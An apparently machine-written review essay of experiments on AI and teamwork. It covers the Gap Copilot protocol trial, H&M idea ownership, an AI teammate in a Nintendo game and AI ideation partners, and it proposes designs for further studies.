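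In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. It makes no random choices and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination computer scientists had sought for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. Their part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

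These results show that AI can go beyond small variations on what people already know, because it reached answers that experts had looked for and missed. Exploration depends on discarding failures, and mathematics suits it because a proof is right or wrong and a computer can often check it. Even ten failures for every success take little effort to rule out. A biologist with eleven ideas for a drug, ten of them bad, has to test them in a laboratory, which takes more work.

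People had also posed all of these questions. The model only searched for answers, while scientists who explore also come up with new questions. If mathematicians all used AI on lists of known problems, they could solve far more of them and still ask fewer new questions, though nobody has measured whether this is happening.

Neither result shows whether teams outperform individuals. Three people wrote the spanning-tree paper, but one person might have obtained the same ideas from the same model, and there is no count of the people and teams who tried similar problems with AI and made no progress. OpenAI's project has a known number of attempts, but no group of people worked on the same 4,000 problems for comparison. The solved problems had been open, but that does not replace a comparison group. A list of open problems excludes everything mathematicians have already solved, so people working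 without AI automatically score zero on it.

### Tests that could decide it

The narrowing in Hao and colleagues' data is the easiest result to test further. Researchers could apply the same measure to papers that use another new method, such as a type of microscope or gene sequencing. If those papers cluster as much as AI papers do, the clustering comes from using a specialized method, not from AI. Researchers could also follow scientists before and after their first AI paper to see whether they moved towards data-rich topics or were already working on them.

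Testing whether AI changes which questions scientists ask would require random assignment. Nearly every scientist can already use a chatbot, so a funder would have to hold a lottery among qualified applicants for something scarcer, such as a large budget for AI agents. The funder would then track winners and losers for several years, measure each group's range of topics both in total and per thousand papers, and have experts judge the work without knowing who had won.

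Mathematics offers the quickest way to compare teams with individuals. Researchers could give the same newly posed problems to one mathematician with AI, two working together with AI, two working separately with AI, and AI alone, then use a proof checker to mark the answers. They would count the hours of labour and the number of different problems each arrangement solved. If one arrangement solved 10% of its problems and another 15%, researchers would need nearly 700 attempts per arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of work for pairs of mathematicians, but OpenAI's model attempted almost six times as many problems in one project.

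## Does the way a team uses AI decide the result?

When AI adds little to people's work, one explanation is that they used it badly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a workplace experiment in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, in which some of 250 employees received access to ChatGPT. Among those given access, creativity ratings rose only for employees who habitually plan, monitor and adjust their own thinking. MIT Sloan concludes from this experiment that employees must learn how to engage with AI instead of passively relying on it. But the researchers did not assign these thinking habits to anyone, so the employees who benefited may simply have been more able or more motivated.

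The idea that the way a team uses AI decides the result is also hard to refute, because anyone can blame a disappointing result on poor use after seeing it. A fair test gives everyone the same AI and randomly assigns how they use it. Ju and Aral did not randomly assign task talk or delegation.

### A shared protocol that made pairs worse

Farach and colleagues ran this kind of test at Gap Inc. in 2026. They paired the 388 employees, mostly with someone from the same part of the company, and assigned half of the 194 pairs to a protocol called Create-Out-Loud. Each pair had to meet on Microsoft Teams, talk through their plan for adopting AI in their department, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. The protocol was meant to keep colleagues talking to each other and to get both people's knowledge into the draft. The other pairs had the same Copilot and 30 minutes, but could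 work however they liked.

| | Free use of Copilot | Shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length in words | 740 | 454 |
| Plans that reached the researchers' 70% quality threshold | 68.8% | 33.8% |

Pairs who followed a protocol for using AI together, which the researchers had designed to improve results, scored 0.81 SD lower than pairs left to themselves, on all four parts of the marking scheme. That gap is more than twice the 0.37 SD that AI added to individuals' proposals at P&G. The tasks and graders differed, so the comparison is loose, but the way people use AI can apparently matter as much as having it.

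Some of the difference may come from the grader, GPT-4o-mini, which gave longer plans higher marks. Adjusting for length cuts the difference from 5.0 points to 3.3. That adjustment could go too far, because the protocol may have shortened some plans by using up the pair's time, which would be part of its harm. Eight trained people who graded a sample gave much lower marks than the AI but ranked the plans in a similar order (a correlation of 0.79).

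A more serious weakness is that all the protocol pairs worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning. In earlier research, time of day changed performance by 0.2 to 0.3 SD, too little to explain the result. But network connections could also have been worse in the afternoon, or the facilitators more tired, and many protocol pairs never connected. Farach and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

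Failed calls do not fully explain why the protocol pairs scored lower than the morning pairs. The researchers could classify 62 of the protocol pairs that produced a plan. The 22 pairs that met and used Copilot together averaged 12.5 points, about the same as the 23 that could not meet (12.3). The 17 that met but used Copilot separately averaged 9.8, and the morning pairs with comparable records averaged 17.2. Nobody assigned pairs to these categories, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But if the protocol worked whenever people could carry it out, the 22 pairs that did so should have scored closer to the morning pairs.

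A plausible reason is that the protocol allowed pairs to produce a draft only through conversation. Only one person can speak at a time, which was the main cause of lost ideas in Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming experiments. Copilot could also draw only on what the pair said aloud. The morning pairs could write, talk or consult Copilot in any order. They also worked in pairs with AI, so the result is evidence against a compulsory procedure, not against working with a colleague.

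Participants did not seem to notice the difference. The protocol pairs rated the experience 3.5 on a five-point scale and the others rated it 3.4, so a satisfaction survey would not have given a company reason to drop the protocol.

### Training that helped only at the top

Later the same day, each employee worked alone on a reply to worries about data privacy, job losses and energy use from AI at Gap. Beforehand, the employees who had followed the protocol received training that presented AI as a "thought partner" and compared Copilot to a smart intern who needs context and feedback. They practised going back and forth with it instead of typing a single query as they would into a search engine. The others received ordinary training in Copilot's features and prompt writing.

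The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 points out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The thought-partner group did better only at the top of the range. Among those who handed in a reply, 77.0% of the thought-partner group received full marks, compared with 61.8% of the others. Based on the published figures, those who fell short of full marks averaged about 12 with the thought-partner training and 13 without it.

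This gain is doubtful because the AI grader gave full marks to more than two-thirds of all replies, so it could barely distinguish good work from excellent work. Farach and colleagues decided to count perfect scores after they had seen this. Human graders were also much stricter, giving an average of 11.8 where the AI gave 17.3.

More people also dropped out of the thought-partner group, where only 87 of 194 handed in a reply, compared with 123 of 194 in the other group. Counting everyone, 67 people with the thought-partner training and 76 without it received full marks, so the advantage disappears. Depending on who dropped out, the true effect on the chance of full marks could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower to 31 points higher. The thought-partner group had also just struggled through the shared protocol, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from that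 of the earlier frustration.

Evidence for other kinds of training is mixed. *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a field experiment with 515 young companies in an accelerator, a programme that supports fast-growing startups. Founders who learned how other firms organize work around AI identified 44% more potential uses for it than a comparison group, and the researchers also report differences in tasks completed, customers and revenue. However, finding more uses for AI does not necessarily lead to better products. At Boston Consulting Group, consultants who received a short introduction to prompting got the brand-strategy case right less often than those who used GPT-4 without it. Training in how to use AI may make people more confident in it even where it is wrong.

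### Starting without AI and feeling that an idea is yours

*Ideas Are a Dime a Dozen with GenAI*, a July 2026 Harvard Business School working paper by Moran Lazar and colleagues, describes an experiment at the clothing company H&M that varied when employees used AI. The researchers asked 403 employees from nine departments and 23 branches for more sustainable ways to use retail space. Each person spent 15 minutes generating ideas and 15 minutes choosing one and explaining it. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o throughout, to start with it and finish alone, or to start alone and then use it.

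People who had some time without AI felt more strongly that the final idea was theirs, especially if they had thought of the first idea themselves. Those who felt more ownership were also more willing to promote the idea in the company's innovation programme. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership*, this feeling could grow or weaken as people worked. Some people added their own expertise to an idea from the AI and came to see it as theirs. For others, the AI's elaborations made their own idea more generic and less connected to their experience.

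People can feel strong ownership of a bad idea, so the ownership result does not show that starting alone produces better ideas. Everyone in the experiment used GPT-4o at some point, so the result also cannot show how much less ownership people feel when they use AI than when they work without it.

Ownership could still matter to a company because ideas need someone to argue for them. Suppose an idea begun by AI would be worth 10 to the company and one begun by an employee would be worth 8. If employees get the AI's idea adopted half the time and their own 70% of the time, the employee's idea is worth more on average, at 5.6 against 5.0. But the H&M employees only said they were willing to promote their ideas, minutes after finishing, and nobody has reported whether they then did so for months alongside other work. Pride could also make people worse at dropping a poor idea, and P&G's employees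 were already worse at choosing among their ideas when they had AI.

AI can improve the quality of people's ideas without reducing their sense of ownership. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment with about 500 people that compared an AI that rewrote their ideas with one that only asked questions or made suggestions. Both raised quality, but only the rewriting AI made the ideas more alike and reduced ownership. *Between the Spark and the System*, an online experiment with 400 people, likewise found more ownership when AI assisted with a creative task than when it did the task for them.

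All of these participants worked alone, and ownership may be different in a team. A colleague who helped shape an idea has a stake in it, as an R&D employee at P&G might have in a marketer's proposal. But each member may also feel less responsible for a shared idea.

### A better player and a worse team

AI can also take over a teammate's job. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, tested this with a Nintendo game in which partners have one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe. The 110 two-person teams played two to a screen, so players also had to avoid bumping into the other team. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some randomly chosen teams with the game's built-in computer player, and everyone played six more rounds. This AI was not a language model, and its partner could not discuss a plan with it.

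Kogut gave the main figures in an interview, Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024). The AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round when playing alone, compared with 6.4 for people. Only 3% of the people did better than the AI. Yet in the first round after the replacement, teams with the AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The difference halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last.

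A better player can lower a team's score because the score also depends on how well the partners fit together. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be what the two would collect separately and *L* the process loss:

$$\text{team score} = s_1 + s_2 - L .$$

Replacing a person with the AI adds 1.1 ingredients to the sum, so the team does worse whenever *L* rises by more than 1.1. According to the interview, the total shortfall was three ingredients over six rounds, or about 4%, which implies that an all-human team collected about 12.5 per round. The other figures in the table follow from that.

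| | Sum of solo scores | Team score | Process loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12.8 | 12.5 | 0.3 |
| Person and AI, first round together | 13.9 | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| Person and AI, last round | 13.9 | 12.5 | 1.4 |

These estimates are rough, since people may have played differently in the opening solo rounds, but they suggest that the recovery was incomplete. By the last round, the teams with AI had caught up with the all-human teams, though with a stronger player they should have been about 9% ahead.

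People who play together learn to predict each other's moves, and that knowledge becomes useless when a partner moves by different rules. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people with an AI partner anticipated its movements less well, collided more and collected less themselves. They also disliked it, and in surveys 84% preferred their human teammates, even though the whole team earned a bonus for doing well. Kogut says that lower sociability reduced motivation, effort and trust.

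Poor coordination is a more likely cause of the sudden drop than distrust. Performance recovered within six rounds, even though people were more suspicious of the AI after playing with it than before. If distrust had been the main problem, scores should have stayed low. Distrust might do more damage in a job that lasts for years, where people can avoid a colleague they dislike.

Any newcomer, human or AI, could disrupt a team. The abstract of an earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI* describes randomly introducing new human players as well as automated ones. But the 8% figure compares teams with AI to teams that kept both members, so it includes the effect of losing a familiar partner. Kogut argues that the AI had a further effect, saying that the all-human team on the same screen also got worse, but only when the newcomer was an AI.

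The losses were concentrated in teams with low or medium skill. Highly skilled teams collected slightly more with an AI partner, apparently because their routines could accommodate one. The truss experiment had the reverse result, with AI hurting the strong teams. This may be because the two AIs had different jobs. The truss assistant gave advice on decisions that strong designers already made well, whereas the game's AI did its own share of the work and its partner needed skill to adapt to its play.

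The result applies best to work in which people must act at the same moment. Two employees writing a proposal can wait for each other, and people in the mixed drone-fleet teams could send their AI partners extra messages when the problem changed. The game also measured only the amount collected, so it provides no evidence about the quality or breadth of a search.

More time does not always improve the way people use AI. Rice Business describes an experiment in which people working with AI were no more creative after several rounds than at the start. People without it had caught up by the seventh round. Most participants with AI kept asking for more ideas instead of developing the ones they had.

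### Many ideas or a few, offered or on request

The AI's behaviour can vary even when its job in the team stays the same. In *Designing AI for team ideation*, Xiao, Chen and Liu (2025) tested four versions of an AI partner with 52 students in China, nearly all of them studying design. Working face to face, the 26 pairs designed a shared room for roommates with clashing habits and a campus cafeteria that students would want to use. For each problem, they brainstormed with the AI for 20 minutes, then spent 10 minutes developing one idea into a sketch without it.

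Each pair worked on two problems, one with an AI that kept introducing new topics and the other with an AI that developed the pair's own ideas. For half of the pairs the AI contributed unprompted, and for the rest it contributed only when asked. A researcher in another room secretly operated the AI, using text from ChatGPT that a program had filtered by similarity to what the pair had already discussed. This kept the AI's behaviour consistent, but it also means the study did not test a working product. Two experts scored the designs out of 100 without knowing which version of the AI a pair had used.

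| | AI offering many ideas | AI developing a few |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas in the brainstorm (weighted count) | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| Practicability of the design | 76.9 | 71.5 |
| Completeness of the design | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| Innovation of the design | 73.7 | 70.3 |
| Overall score | 73.7 | 73.0 |

Pairs produced more ideas and more practical designs when the AI offered many ideas, and more complete designs when it developed a few. The differences in innovation and overall score could be due to chance. The gap in the number of ideas arose partly because the researchers counted an addition to an existing idea as only 0.3 of a new one. Pairs also adopted far more of the AI's suggestions when it offered many, so some of the extra ideas were the AI's own.

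Whether the AI spoke up or waited made almost no difference by itself, with overall scores of 73.4 and 73.3. Xiao and colleagues conclude that an AI that volunteers many different ideas leads to the best designs, but the published averages imply a score of 75.7 for that version and 74.8 for the AI that waited and then developed the pair's ideas. With 13 pairs in each group, that difference is too small to show which is better.

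They recommend generating many ideas early and developing them later, which seems sensible, but no pair worked that way because the pairs had the AI only for the brainstorm. The experiment also had no individuals working alone and no teams without AI. It compares four kinds of team with AI, so it cannot show that any of them outperforms an unaided team.

Seven design professionals interviewed by Xiao and colleagues agreed with most of the results, though two doubted that the AI's style had much direct effect on a team's mood. Another said that being outperformed by AI can weaken people's sense of having contributed, and that this effect can be stronger in front of teammates than when people work with AI alone. This would be a drawback specific to teams, and Xiao and colleagues could not detect it from the students' satisfaction ratings without a solo group for comparison.

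### What researchers have varied

The table lists the conditions that researchers deliberately changed, including those in the Tsinghua experiment.

| Condition | What happened | How much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Time without AI increased ownership at H&M | One study of individuals, with no result for quality |
| Shared or separate use | Compulsory shared drafting lowered quality at Gap, and a chatbot for each member was no better than one per team at Tsinghua | One study of each comparison |
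| Role of the AI | An AI that replaced a player lowered team scores at first, and students' designs differed with the AI's style | One team study of each role, plus experiments with individuals |
| Training | No clear average gain from thought-partner training at Gap | One study of this training |
| Time to adapt | The loss in the Nintendo game disappeared after six rounds | One team study, in which every team had the same time |

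Each finding about teams rests on a single experiment, and none of the experiments randomly assigned time to adapt. The claim that use matters has fairly good support, since the same Copilot produced very different work at Gap. To support the stronger claim that disappointing results come from poor use, researchers would have to specify good use in advance and then show that it helps. The clearest attempt to do this with teams made them perform worse. Poor use also can't explain every disappointing result, because some tasks fall outside the "jagged frontier" of what AI does well, however carefully a team organizes itself.

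### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments varied both the number of people and the way they used AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* compared individuals and pairs at P&G with and without AI, but everyone with AI could use it as they wished. At Gap, only pairs received the shared protocol and only individuals received the thought-partner training. At H&M, everyone worked alone. A company therefore cannot tell from these experiments whether a procedure that works for one person also works for a team, or whether teams with AI would outperform individuals with AI if they used it differently.

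A simple version would have four groups. Some people would work alone and others in pairs, and half of each would use AI freely while the other half wrote down their own ideas before opening it. Let *W* be the average score of those who write first and *F* that of those who use AI freely. The quantity of interest is

$$(W_{\text{pair}} - F_{\text{pair}}) - (W_{\text{solo}} - F_{\text{solo}}) .$$

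If writing first raised pairs by 0.5 SD and individuals by 0.1 SD, the difference would be +0.4 SD, and the procedure would help mainly by making teams work better. A difference near zero would mean that writing first is a good way to use AI with or without a colleague. Girotra and colleagues found that groups without AI had better top ideas when members started alone, so a benefit for teams is at least plausible.

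Researchers could form nominal groups at no extra cost by pooling the results of pairs of solo workers. They should spread every group across mornings and afternoons, count people who fail to finish, and use human raters who do not know how anyone worked. Running the experiment over several sessions would show whether people adapt. To find out whether ownership matters, they would have to check months later which proposals somebody had pushed for.

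The sample size needed depends on the size of the effect. If a procedure harmed pairs as much as the one at Gap did and left individuals unaffected, a study with 48 individuals or pairs in each group, or 288 people in all, would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an interaction of 0.4 SD would take 196 per group, or 1,176 people, about 50% more than the 791 in the P&G analysis.
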